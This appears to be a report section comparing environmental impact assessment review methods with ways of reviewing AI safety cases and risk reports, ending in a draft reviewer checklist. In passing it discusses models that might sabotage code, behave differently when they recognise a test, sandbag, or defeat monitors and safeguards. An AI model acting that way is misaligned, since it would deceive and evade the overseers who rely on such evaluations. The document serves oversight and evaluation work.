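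The EPA did not use every combination. A project with an LO had no number, and an EC could have a 1 or a 2 but not a 3, perhaps because nobody could be confident from an inadequate report that a project's problems were modest. A 3 could also stand alone, presumably for drafts too poor to support any opinion of the project.

The number also depended on which alternatives the draft considered. If the EPA identified a reasonable, less harmful option similar to those in the draft, it could give a 2. If the option was outside the range the agency had considered, the EPA could give a 3. An agency could therefore describe its preferred project perfectly and still get the lowest rating because it had considered too narrow a range of alternatives.

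### What reviewers have found

Lee and colleagues cite a study of early British reports in which two-thirds of a sample from 1988–89 were unsatisfactory, falling to about two-fifths in 1990–91. The European Commission later found that the share of satisfactory reports in eight countries rose from 50% in 1990–91 to 71% in 1994–96. Lee and colleagues credit better guidance, training and experience for the improvement, although we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed.

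More recent studies cover a wider range of projects. Of Huysamen's 24 park reports, 92% were satisfactory overall. Tilakram graded 26 South African reports, 16 from before a 2014 rule change and ten from after it, and all were satisfactory. *A systematic quality assessment of Environmental Impact Statements* (Anifowose, Lawler and colleagues, 2016) graded 19 reports on Nigerian oil and gas projects and found 53% satisfactory. Because nearly all the South African reports passed, the share graded A or B is more informative for them than the pass rate.

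| Review area | Huysamen, 24 reports: A or B | Tilakram, 16 reports under old rules: A or B | Tilakram, 10 reports under new rules: A or B | Anifowose and colleagues, 19 reports: A, B or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 88% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Impacts | 58% | 44% | 90% | 42% |
| Alternatives and mitigation | 75% | 56% | 80% | 58% |
| Communication | 96% | 69% | 100% | 95% |
| Overall | 83% | 69% | 100% | 53% |

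Communication gets the best grades in every column. In the park and Nigerian reports, description gets clearly better grades than the assessment of impacts, which fits what Lee and colleagues saw in the 1990s. Tilakram's results show the reverse, but by only one report in each of her two groups.

The detailed grades suggest that writers do well when they can describe something, but worse when they have to calculate a figure and defend it. Only three of the 24 park reports got an A or B for predicting impacts in measurable quantities, and only five of the 19 Nigerian reports used any predictive modelling. The same weakness appears in the descriptive area, where just 37% of the Nigerian reports dealt satisfactorily with waste, because most named the types of waste but gave little information about the amounts.

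A report can predict impacts badly and still pass, which is worrying because prediction is the main purpose of the assessment. Ten of the Nigerian reports were satisfactory overall but only eight were satisfactory on impacts, so at least two passed despite failing in that area. In the park sample, 20 reports got an A or B overall but only 14 did on impacts, so at least six got a good overall grade while being just satisfactory (C) or worse on impacts. These reviewers were using their judgement, so evidently an overall grade can hide a weak area even without averaging. Lee and Colley's separate requirement of at least a C in every area would have caught the two Nigerian reports.

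The choice of criteria also affects what reviewers find. After trying the package on three reports, Anifowose and colleagues added a fifth area on decommissioning, which means closing and removing wells, pipelines and other equipment. This was the weakest area, with only four of 19 reports rated satisfactory on it. Most reports just cited the official guidelines and promised to follow them. The standard package mentions decommissioning only in passing, so reviewers who relied on it could easily have missed the problem.

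It is less clear whether new rules lead to better reports. Tilakram concludes that the 2014 rules did, since the share of reports with an A or B rose from 69% to 100%, but she had only ten reports from after the change. The statistics are also unreliable. Tilakram describes a test for matched pairs, although the reports were not paired, then gives results from a different test. She calls one difference significant with a p-value of 0.117, well above her threshold of 0.05, but this could be a typing error. Sandham and van Heerden's *Does enhanced regulation improve EIA report quality?* found that the quality of South African reports fell slightly after an earlier rule change in 2006.

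Anifowose and colleagues found no significant overall improvement in the quality of Nigerian reports between 1998 and 2008. With only nine or ten reports in each period, they could easily have missed a moderate improvement. They found a significant improvement in the treatment of alternatives and mitigation, but only after moving one report from the earlier group to the later one. Because they tested several areas and two ways of dividing the sample, one significant result would not be surprising even without a real improvement.

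### Would another reviewer give the same grades?

The criteria leave a lot to opinion, because reviewers have to decide whether a method is "appropriate" and whether an omission is minor. The Manchester team tried to reduce this problem by having two or more people grade the same report independently. Where the grades differed significantly, the team looked for the cause and rewrote any ambiguous wording. Lee and colleagues report a "substantial level of agreement", especially on the higher-level grades, but give no figure for it.

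Reviewers can also agree on the overall grade but disagree about the reasons. Huysamen and a second reviewer independently graded two of the park reports. They differed slightly on many sub-categories but gave the same overall grades. This is reassuring for a researcher comparing countries, but a developer who has to fix the report might get a different list of faults from each reviewer. Reviewers are also likely to agree by chance when most reports pass. Two people who each passed 22 out of 24 reports at random would agree about 85% of the time.

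After the first two reports, one person graded the rest. Huysamen argues that this saved time and kept the standard consistent, but it gives up the benefit the quarry's reviewers got from comparing notes. Anifowose and colleagues also used a single reviewer, because access to the reports was confidential. The reviewer graded six of the 19 reports again four weeks later, which can show whether the grading was stable but not whether someone else would have agreed with it. Huysamen cites research suggesting that groups are more critical than individuals. If so, part of the difference in grades between two studies could come from the number of reviewers.

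Grades also vary with what counts as the report. Lee and colleagues describe a similar package for environmental appraisals, which assess local land-use plans instead of single projects. Reviewers applied it to nine appraisals from north-west England, and none was satisfactory on its own. When they also counted information in the plans and related documents, five got a better overall grade, although only one reached a C. Lee and colleagues prefer to judge the appraisal alone because they think it should be self-contained. This seems right if the decision-maker will read only that document, but it could be unfair to an author who has clearly said where to find the rest. The same question will come up for AI developers, who often divide their evidence between a system card and a risk report.

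### Do better reports change decisions?

These studies measured the quality of reports, and a good report does not necessarily lead to a good decision. Sandham and Bond (2015) caution in *EIA report quality* that a good report does not guarantee an effective assessment. Tilakram is less careful and takes the higher grades after 2014 as a sign that decisions had become better informed. That is plausible, but checking it would require examining the decisions.

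Huysamen's sample includes no known refusals, so nobody can use it to test whether a poor report makes refusal more likely. The authorities had approved 17 of the 24 projects, and she was unsure whether they had approved the other seven. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since she got six reports from the parks organisation and found the others online.

The Nigerian results raise the possibility that a report's grade is only weakly related to whether the project is approved. Anifowose and colleagues say that reviews of this kind normally cover reports on approved projects. If all 19 reports in their sample were for approved projects, Nigerian regulators approved nine projects on the basis of unsatisfactory reports.

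Approval is probably the wrong outcome to study, because a better report might lead an authority to approve the same quarry but with shorter working hours or a noise barrier. A developer can also use the review package to find and correct faults in its own draft before submitting it. To measure these effects, researchers would need to compare similar projects whose reports received different grades, and record how the designs and conditions changed as well as whether the authority approved the project.

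## Which impact assessment criteria carry over to AI evidence

An environmental impact report tells the competent authority what a project would probably do, and the authority decides whether to allow it. The report doesn't have to argue that the project is acceptable, whereas a safety case has to argue that a system is safe enough. A quarry company that shows with good measurements that blasting would ruin a valley has written a good impact report, but a developer has failed to make a safety case if equally good tests show that its model would probably sabotage the developer's software.

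Bond and Dusík (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in impact assessment*, describe environmental impact assessment as largely a mandatory process for supporting decisions. Bloomfield and Rushby use "assurance" in a more demanding sense, to mean justifying a claim that a system will cause certain harms at most very rarely, such as once in a million uses. They welcome recent work that makes AI more reliable, but say it is not assurance unless someone also justifies a limit on how often the system will fail.

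Risk reports partly share the purposes of both impact reports and safety cases. Anthropic describes the risks of its models, much as a quarry company describes noise and dust, and then argues that the benefits justify the residual risk. It makes sense to judge the description largely by the standards for impact reports and the argument by the standards for safety cases.

### Sorting the criteria

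The criteria in this table come from impact assessment. The verdicts and reasons are original analysis and do not come from a published study.

| Criterion | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the proposal | Nearly unchanged | Nobody can judge a quarry or a model without knowing its scale, users and surroundings |
| Disclosed uncertainty | Nearly unchanged | A hidden gap in the data misleads decision-makers in either field |
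| Plain summary | Nearly unchanged | Officials and executives both rely on short versions |
| Alternatives | Nearly unchanged | An older model or a delay is as real an option as a different site |
| Views of those affected | With some changes | A quarry has neighbours, while a model could harm people anywhere |
| Baseline | Needs rewriting | Other companies' models keep changing the situation without the project |
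| Prediction | Needs rewriting | A company can forecast noise as a range, but has to put an upper limit on a rare catastrophe |
| Significance | Needs rewriting | There is no agreed limit for catastrophic AI risk |
| Mitigation | Needs rewriting | People, and possibly the model itself, may try to defeat a safeguard |
| Monitoring | Needs rewriting | Some harms would be impossible to correct after anyone noticed them |

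EIANZ's *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, an article from a professional body in Australia and New Zealand, suggests that people who write impact reports avoid expressing uncertainty partly because they want to appear confident and avoid challenge. An AI developer approaching a launch date probably has similar motives.

The baseline is harder to carry over. *Guidance for Implementing the Impact Assessment Follow-up International Best Practice Principles*, from the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), defines it as the circumstances before a development goes ahead. For M, the hypothetical coding model, a reasonable baseline is the number of harmful changes that human engineers already let through. For a public release, the developer has to decide whether the baseline includes the models its competitors already offer.

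Suppose ten companies offer similar models, and there is a 5% chance that a criminal uses one of them to cause a disaster. If one company withdrew its model, the criminal would probably switch to another, and the chance might fall only to 4.9%. Each company could truthfully report that it adds 0.1 percentage points. Those additions total one percentage point, so the ten reports together would leave out most of the 5%. Anthropic's policy allows a version of this argument if its board and oversight trust approve. A developer that uses it should state the total risk as well as its own addition.

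Mitigation often fails even when nobody is trying to defeat it. *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines* (Kuipers, Maest and colleagues, 2006) found that American mines for metals such as gold and copper commonly harmed water quality, most often because mitigation had failed. An AI developer has to deal with ordinary failures like these as well as deliberate attacks. Besides a list of safeguards, a reader therefore needs to know who tried to break them, how hard they tried and what would happen if one failed.

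Environmental authorities can sometimes approve a project with uncertain impacts, monitor it and correct problems later. Bloomfield and Rushby consider learning this way acceptable for new technologies if society can tolerate some failures, but not if the harm would be irreversible. In that case, they suggest using similar techniques to detect early warnings and near misses. For M, the company could count the harmful changes that the monitoring software misses but a human reviewer catches. If that number rose, the company could stop using M before a harmful change reached live software.

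### What AI documents need in addition

Criteria for impact reports do little to address four problems that matter for AI. This list is also original analysis.

- The argument has to be valid. Reviewers using the Lee and Colley package look for conclusions without reasons, but a developer can give a reason for every statement and still fail to establish the top-level claim.
- The model may behave differently in a test. A valley doesn't become quieter when an engineer sets up a microphone, although a quarry manager might arrange a quiet week.
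- The system may change within weeks. A company might run a quarry for decades under one plan, while a single update could invalidate the evidence about M.
- The developer may have to withhold evidence. A detailed account of how a monitor works could help somebody evade it. The document should say what is missing, why, and who outside the company has seen it.

### How often impact predictions come true

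Auditors have compared the predictions in impact reports with what happened after construction, and the results are mixed. Impact assessment therefore may not have firmer evidence than AI developers do.

*Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia* (Buckley, 1991) was the first national audit of such predictions. It used only predictions that were quantified, important and testable, and found an average accuracy of 44%. This figure measures how close the predictions came to the actual impacts, not the share that were right. Accuracy averaged 33% where the impact was worse than predicted and 53% where it was as predicted or milder. Buckley reports this difference as statistically significant, though his margins of error suggest it was borderline. The three averages together imply that roughly 45% of the predictions were too optimistic.

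The results for Britain look better, but they cover only the predictions that auditors could check. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000) covers 865 predictions about 28 projects. Auditors could check 488 of them and judged 79% of those accurate or nearly accurate. They couldn't check the other 377, mainly because data were missing or the prediction was vague or tied to a particular time. The share of all 865 predictions that were accurate or nearly accurate could therefore be anywhere from 44%, if every unchecked prediction was wrong, to 88%, if every one was right.

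This 44% does not confirm Buckley's, because the two figures measure different things. The British audit also shows how a vague report can protect its author. If a company predicts "some disturbance to wildlife", auditors may have to leave the prediction out of the accuracy figure.

The British auditors found only six impacts that nobody had predicted. EIANZ agrees that reports rarely miss an impact completely, though over- and underestimates are common. This is encouraging for assessments of roads and quarries, where planners have seen many earlier projects, but it is much weaker evidence that AI developers can list the important hazards of a new kind of system.

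Other audits have looked at particular types of project. Maest and Kuipers (2007), in *Importance of Improved Geology and Geochemistry to Improving the Environmental Impact Statement*, found that predictions about water quality at 25 American mines were largely unreliable and that mining had pushed contamination over the limits at 76% of the sites. The 76% includes any sites where the company predicted the contamination correctly, so it is not an error rate. Earthworks, a group that campaigns against harm from mining, supported publication of the original study, which is a reason to check the data carefully but not to dismiss the finding.

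*Weak Relationship Between Risk Assessment Studies and Recorded Mortality in Wind Farms* compares data from 53 impact assessments with the number of birds killed at 20 completed wind farms. Assessors had counted birds before construction and assumed that deaths would rise in proportion to the number they saw, but there was no clear relationship between predicted risk and actual deaths. Even if the counts were accurate, they were a poor proxy for collisions. A model's behaviour on an artificial task can likewise be a poor proxy for its behaviour in real use.

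Claimed benefits also need auditing, because authorities often approve a harmful project on the grounds that the benefits outweigh the harm. *Years late and millions short* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) examined three coal mines in endangered caribou habitat in British Columbia and found that they delivered only 59% of the predicted employment and 34% of the predicted corporate tax revenue. Three mines are a small sample, but the finding is relevant to any AI risk report that weighs benefits against risks. A developer that doubles its estimate of the benefit also doubles the highest probability of harm it can call tolerable.

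*Environmental auditing*, a study of artificial waterways in Western Australia, reports broadly encouraging results. It checked both whether the predictions were accurate and whether the developers had met the conditions of their approval. Readers of an AI developer's safety case or risk report need both checks, because a correct prediction about a monitored model is of little use if someone turns the monitor off.

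Auditing an AI developer's main prediction would often reveal very little. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, which most people would consider far too high. A developer who predicted a year without a catastrophe would be right 99% of the time. Predictions about frequent events would be more useful. Before using M, for example, the company could predict that reviewers will reject 2–4% of its changes and that the monitor will flag fewer than five a week. If the actual figures were 12% and 40, readers would have good reason to doubt that the company understood M well enough to rule out rarer problems. Accurate predictions would be reassuring, but wouldn't establish the claim about catastrophe.

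### Alternatives and the people affected

A safety case can be complete without mentioning any alternative. Impact reports normally compare a project with other options, and the authority can also consider what would happen if nobody built it. AI developers should adopt this practice, because an option can be safe enough and still be worse than an alternative.

Suppose that releasing a model now has a benefit of 100 and an expected loss of 20, for a net value of 80. Waiting three months for better monitoring would reduce the benefit by 5 and halve the expected loss, for a net value of 85. Releasing now passes the test that the benefit must exceed the expected loss, but waiting is better. If the developer describes only the immediate release, a decision-maker can approve it without noticing the better option.

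The alternatives should include not proceeding at all. In *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI*, Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab (2024) discuss a survey by the consultancy EY of whether assessment methods contain a "no-go clause". Under such a clause, an organisation should not develop, buy or use a system if the risks are too high or it cannot reduce them. Without one, assessors may end up looking only for conditions under which the organisation can go ahead.

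Skoric and colleagues also make the involvement of affected people one of five dimensions for judging an AI impact assessment. The other four are the norms behind the assessment, the rules for carrying it out, its methods and its oversight. They derived these dimensions from research on assessments of AI, privacy, health, human rights and the environment.

The people to consult about a quarry are fairly easy to identify, but a frontier model might affect almost everyone. Developers could still consult groups with a particular stake, such as hospitals that rely on software the model helps to write. These groups would probably have little to add about the statistics of a sabotage test, but they could say much more about how long a hospital can work without its computers, and therefore how severe an outage would be. The public also has a legitimate interest in how much risk a company may impose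 on it, a question DeepMind's researchers left to society.

### Canada's algorithmic impact assessments

Some governments and companies have already adapted impact assessment for AI, but their methods vary widely. Skoric and colleagues cite Stahl and colleagues' review of 38 methods, which found that some focus on data and others on consultation, and that some emphasise publication and others internal compliance.

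Canada has required its federal departments to use one such method since 2019. It covers automated systems that make or support administrative decisions about people. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) lists the employment and transport agencies and the federal police among its users. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the current form has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Departments complete it when they begin designing a system and again before putting it into use. They also have to update it when the system's functions or scope change, a sensible rule for any AI system.

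The answers produce a risk score of up to 169 points. A score of up to 25% of the maximum puts the system at Level I (little or no impact), and anything above 75% puts it at Level IV (very high impact). If the department gets at least 80% of the 77 points available for mitigation, it can deduct 15% from its risk score. The level determines which safeguards and reviews the department needs.

The Manchester team used letters to discourage this kind of adding up, which can produce strange results. The calculations below are original analysis based on the official scoring rules.

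A system with 135 risk points scores 80% and belongs at Level IV. It stays there with 61 mitigation points, but a 62nd qualifies it for the deduction, which lowers its score to 68% and moves it to Level III. The minimum number of expert reviewers then drops from two to one. Consultation accounts for only ten of the mitigation points, so a department could get none of those ten and still qualify.

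A total score can also hide serious impacts. The 20 questions about impact are worth at most 52 points, slightly fewer than the questions about data. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and no points for anything else would score 31%, which the form classifies as "moderate". This combination is unlikely in practice, but a form for assessing impact should not allow the worst possible impact answers to produce a "moderate" rating.

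The treatment of missing information is more worrying. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for questions about risk it means that an unknown risk counts as a low one. A safety case presumes that a system is unsafe until evidence shows otherwise, so AI developers should not copy the rule.

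### Canada's peer review rule

Outside experts can correct some of these problems. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires a review for every system at Level II or above. One expert is enough at Levels II and III, but Level IV requires at least two experts and two independent reports. Reviewers first check the department's answers against its documents. If the answers need correcting, they pause the review until the department has dealt with the errors, because a wrong score could lead to the wrong requirements. *Complete the review checklist*, the form for reviewers, includes a question about whether any discrepancy would change the impact level.

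Systems at Level I need no peer review, so a department that answers "unknown" often enough may score low enough that nobody outside has to check its answers. A better rule would require a review whenever the department cannot answer an important question.

Much of the rest would suit AI safety documents. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before it puts the system into use. It may choose the summary for security, privacy or intellectual property reasons if it justifies the choice. Reviewers separate major problems from minor ones, and a senior official considers the review together with the department's response. Reviewers must disclose conflicts of interest, though the department chooses the reviewers and may pay them. The Government of Canada recommends that any payment go to the reviewer's institution where possible.

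According to the *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, the earlier peer review rule did not specify when a review should take place or require departments to release any information about it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has also expanded the form, which once had 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation. These changes show that the government has found and corrected weaknesses in the procedure, but not that departments answer the questions accurately or build safer systems. To find that out, researchers would have to compare the published answers with how the systems performed, as auditors have done for mines and wind farms.

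Canada's method would also need a wider scope to cover frontier AI. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes systems in test environments. That exclusion is reasonable for a program that calculates benefits, because the program can't wrongly refuse anyone a payment until it handles real claims. But a frontier model could cause harm during training or testing if it gained access to other systems.

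### Is it worth borrowing the criteria?

The best argument for borrowing impact assessment criteria is that basic omissions are common and easy to find. In an afternoon, a non-specialist with a form based on these criteria could probably have found several of the gaps in DeepMind's safety case, such as the missing details about who would use the model. DeepMind could then have filled them before the experts began their review, leaving them more time for the difficult questions about stealth and human oversight. The criteria also draw attention to alternatives and affected people, which a developer in a hurry to release its model has little incentive to discuss.

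However, a good grade could give decision-makers unjustified confidence. A developer could describe its model fully, admit uncertainty, compare alternatives and write a clear summary, and still base its top-level claim on an evaluation that the model had recognised as a test. The prediction audits add to this worry because they show that experienced assessors can be wrong even about birds and water, which do not try to deceive them as a model might. The criteria would also have less force when applied to AI documents, because most reviewers can only ask for missing information. A British planning authority can refuse permission if a project's developer doesn't supply it, as Lee and colleagues note.

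These objections are convincing reasons not to approve an AI system based on a borrowed checklist, but reviewers can still use one to send back a poor document.

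## Designing a review checklist for AI safety documents

A checklist can help reviewers send back poor documents only if it covers the faults that matter and different reviewers answer it similarly. Researchers and developers have written several lists for AI safety documents, but they measure different things. A company can have an excellent policy and ignore it, or describe a badly designed test very clearly, so a good result on one list may not predict a good result on another.

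### What the existing lists judge

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) is a precursor that sets out seven criteria and 21 more specific indicators for grading developers' standing policies. To grade credibility, for instance, reviewers consider whether a clear causal path leads from the policy to an acceptable level of risk, whether evidence supports that path and whether experts find it credible. For robustness, they look for safety margins, backup measures, stress tests and regular revisions. These two criteria concern how well the policy would work if the company followed it. A reviewer of a safety case needs to know whether the company did follow it, and whether that was enough for the model under review.

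*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a much narrower standard, for how developers report the results of benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks) on chemical and biological weapons. It has 28 criteria, on which 23 outside experts gave feedback. Each criterion has a minimum requirement, worth half a point, and further details that earn the full point. For example, a report earns half a point for giving a labelled confidence interval, and the full point if it also gives the number of test runs.

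Anthropic specifies the contents of its risk reports in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026. Each report has to explain how the company chose which threats to assess, and disclose where its safeguards departed from those in the previous report. The company also promises to put significant effort into investigating the case that its models are dangerous. If it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, it will acknowledge this even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. In a full external review, outsiders judge whether the report has enough information and how strong its reasoning is, and say which key claims they disagree with and how Anthropic could reduce the risk further.

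The recommendations for developers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* come closest to a checklist for safety cases. Barrett and colleagues ask developers to identify the strongest and the most uncertain parts of the argument, the evidence that would overturn it and the changes that would invalidate it. They also ask for engineering records, such as a plan that links each safety requirement to the test that supports it. They recommend listing the organisation as the author instead of named employees, because the organisation is responsible for the release and individuals may find criticism hard to take.

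*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) proposes a scoring system for public documents. It is one person's self-published proposal, but unlike most of the other lists, it explicitly addresses weights and missing information.

| List | What it judges | Items | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* | A developer's safety policy | 7 criteria, 21 indicators | A to F for each criterion, no weights |
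| STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | How fully a report describes a benchmark test | 28 criteria, some of them alternatives | 1, 0.5 or 0 for each |
| Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, by Anthropic | A risk report's contents, reasoning and conclusions | 12 topics, plus 4 if the argument relies on competitors' risks; 8 questions for reviewers, half of them on redactions | None |
| Recommendations by Barrett and colleagues | A safety case and the material behind it | 25 in the three main lists | None |
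| Audit framework by Samadi | How well a public document supports a safety claim | 8 categories | 0 to 4, weighted, with a separate confidence label |

Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues wrote a guide to reporting on models that developers use internally, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), partly because laws in California and New York leave companies a lot of discretion over what these reports contain. They want a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds the idea of "privileged tasks", in which a model's work shapes the developer's own research or infrastructure, such as generating training data or running safety evaluations. A model that does these tasks could influence its successors, so a reviewer should find out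 whether it does any of them.

None of these lists is enough to decide whether a safety case can support a decision. Barrett and colleagues' list is the most comprehensive, but it doesn't specify how many gaps are too many. STREAM is much easier to score, but it warns against using it to judge directly whether a model is safe, because a report can meet the standard while describing highly flawed tests. It makes sense to take most of a checklist's content from Barrett and colleagues and most of its form from STREAM.

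### STREAM in use

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and were among the most detailed at the time.

STREAM has 28 criteria, or 23 if each set of alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, counts once. Of the 23, 16 were partly met by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. Individual tests met far fewer. No test in the Gemini report even partly met more than 5 of its 19 applicable criteria, and none in the Claude report met more than 11 of 23. Some of the gaps would be easy to fill. For a test of virology knowledge, DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert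 scores but no confidence intervals.

These omissions can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggests that o3 was no better. OpenAI used a version in which the model had to pick one correct answer from a list. The organisation that developed the test later ran a harder version, in which the model had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but not that the easier format might hide an improvement.

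DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Finding that a model is at least as good as an expert could lead to very different decisions about safeguards than finding that it is better than the previous model.

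No report included a sample question, a full account of elicitation or a description of the results that would have changed its conclusion. The last omission seems the most serious, because a developer that doesn't say in advance which results would worry it can interpret almost any score as reassuring.

All three authors also helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others could reasonably disagree with some of their grades. Three reports from 2025 can't show how well developers report their tests now, and the authors had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. The exercise is better evidence that outsiders can use this kind of list to find specific, fixable gaps.

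### Questions that a document can answer

A reviewer who has only the document can't answer "Is the model safe?", and two reviewers might interpret "Are the tests good?" differently. McCaslin and colleagues replaced vague questions with concrete ones. For instance, they ask about the question-writers' experience in the field and whether anyone independently checked the answer key, rather than asking for a description of how the test was developed. These questions are harder to satisfy with a sentence about "rigorous processes".

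They also give credit only for what is in the document. If the original paper on a test includes experts' scores but the developer's report leaves them out, the report gets no credit for them. This is strict on developers who split their evidence between a system card and a risk report. A precise page reference to the other document seems good enough if the decision-maker receives both.

Reviewers should give page references too. If one reviewer writes "adequate, page 41" and another writes "missing", they can quickly settle the disagreement by checking that page. A reviewer who finds nothing can list the sections they searched. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of the nonprofit's comparison of AI companies, cites pages of the companies' model cards this way.

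In a later edition, the Future of Life Institute also uses "Not Mentioned" as an entry of its own. A checklist needs such an entry because information can be absent for several reasons:

- **Withheld:** the developer says that it has the information and explains why it isn't public.
- **Not mentioned:** the document is silent.
- **Not done:** the developer says that it did not do the work.
- **Not applicable:** the question does not arise, for a reason the reviewer can state.

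Suppose the safety case for M, the invented coding model, doesn't mention whether the red team checked for sandbagging. The team may have checked and forgotten to write it down, or nobody may have thought to check. The reviewer should record "not mentioned", the only accurate entry, and ask the company. If the company had written that it didn't check, the reviewer could skip the question and tell it to do so.

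Deciding how much credit to give is harder. Samadi gives little or none for missing information, but some for redacted information if the developer explains what it withheld and why. STREAM can give full credit for withheld details if an independent body has seen them and vouches for them in the report. It also gives full credit to a developer that didn't test its model under alternative conditions but explains why not. That is a fair way to measure openness, but a decision-maker still lacks the evidence from those tests. Reviewers should therefore credit a developer for disclosing that it didn't run a test, and still list the missing test as a gap.

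### Gates and weights

Suppose a checklist has ten items, each scored from 0 to 4. A safety case gets 4 on nine of them and 0 on the tenth, because the developer tested a different system from the one it deployed. The average is 3.6, which looks excellent even though most of the nine good scores are for careful work on the wrong system.

Giving important items more weight doesn't solve this. Samadi's largest weight is 18 out of 100, for safeguards and residual risk. A document with nothing on that subject and full marks elsewhere would still score 82. For one failure to bring the score below 60, the item would need a weight of more than 40. At most two items could have weights that large, and two would leave fewer than 20 points for all the others.

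Gate items are a simpler solution. An item should be a gate only if failing it makes the other answers irrelevant or leaves the decision-maker unable to decide. Barrett and colleagues found two faults in DeepMind's safety case that meet this test: an undefined safety property, and unresolved defeaters with no argument for accepting the resulting risk.

STREAM treats a report as insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion, which in effect makes each criterion a gate. All three reports from 2025 fail that standard. The standard is a reasonable way to push for better reporting, but it doesn't help reviewers decide which report to send back first. With five gates instead of the 23 in the United Nations manual, a decent document with an independent 97% chance of passing each gate would pass all five about 86% of the time. Reviewers will still sometimes send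 back a decent document, but rewriting it usually takes a few days.

Once a document has passed the gates, a short list of its worst gaps is more useful than an overall score, which adds little. The list shows the developer what to fix and the decision-maker what is still in doubt.

### Separate verdicts on the document and the conclusion

A badly argued safety case can still have a true conclusion, so faults in the document and doubts about the conclusion call for different responses. If M could barely write working code but the company had argued its case badly, the company should rewrite the document, but there would be no cause for alarm. If a clear, honest document showed that human reviewers miss one harmful change in twenty, the company should keep M away from important software.

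The checklist should therefore end with two verdicts. The first is whether the document is fit for the decision, fit after specified corrections, or unfit. The second is whether the reviewer agrees with the conclusion, disagrees, or cannot tell. The US Environmental Protection Agency used to rate projects and the reports on them separately for the same reason. Anthropic's questions for external reviewers also separate whether a report has enough information from whether the reviewer disagrees with it. But reviewers don't have to say whether the report is good enough for a particular decision, so readers of a long review may have to work this out themselves.

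### Measuring agreement between reviewers

Suppose two reviewers independently judge the same 20 items.

| | Second reviewer: adequate | Second reviewer: inadequate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: adequate | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| First reviewer: inadequate | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 14 | 6 | 20 |

The two raters agree on 16 of the 20 items, or 80%. But each rated 70% of the items adequate, so they would often have agreed by chance. If they had assigned the same number of each rating at random, both would have said "adequate" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and "inadequate" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so their expected agreement would be 58%.

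Cohen's kappa measures how far reviewers improve on chance agreement. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ). Here that is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. The reviewers achieved just over half of the possible improvement on chance, a much weaker result than 80% agreement suggests.

Kappa can also reveal a failure that the percentage hides. Suppose the reviewers agree that 16 items are adequate and split the other four evenly, as before, so that each reviewer faults two items that the other considers adequate. They still agree 80% of the time, but chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is about −0.11.

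Twenty items are too few for a precise estimate. Under the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.52 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9, and even that assumes the items are independent. A team that wants to know whether its checklist works should combine results from many documents and look at which items reviewers disagree on. A single disagreement about a gate matters far more than four about wording, because it means the reviewers disagree about whether the document is fit.

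McCaslin and colleagues had five people score two reports with a near-final version of STREAM, then used their feedback to clarify the wording. When Reed and colleagues used the finished version, two of the three independently assessed most of the tests and wrote down their reasons. All three then discussed the results and voted in the few cases where they still disagreed. This is a sensible procedure for any checklist, as long as the reviewers calculate kappa from the answers they gave before the discussion, because agreement afterwards will be close to perfect whatever the quality of the questions.

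### A model checklist

This checklist combines the lists above with problems that reviewers have found in safety cases, and nobody has tested it. Five of its 14 items are gates.

| Item | Question for the reviewer | Gate? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decision | Does the document name the decision, the person who will make it and the main alternatives, including not going ahead? | Yes |
| 2. Claim | Is the top-level claim, including the level of harm, precise enough to say what would count against it? | Yes |
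| 3. System and setting | Does the document list the model version, tools, safeguards, users and any privileged tasks? | No |
| 4. Match | Did the developer test the system it will deploy, or explain why the differences don't matter? | Yes |
| 5. Routes to harm | Does the document explain how the developer looked for hazards, including ones outside its main argument? | No |
| 6. Argument | If every premise were true, would the conclusion follow? | Yes |
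| 7. Tests | Does the document give the tasks, an example, the number of runs, the uncertainty and a useful comparison? | No |
| 8. Best performance | What did testers do to get the model's best performance and to detect sandbagging? | No |
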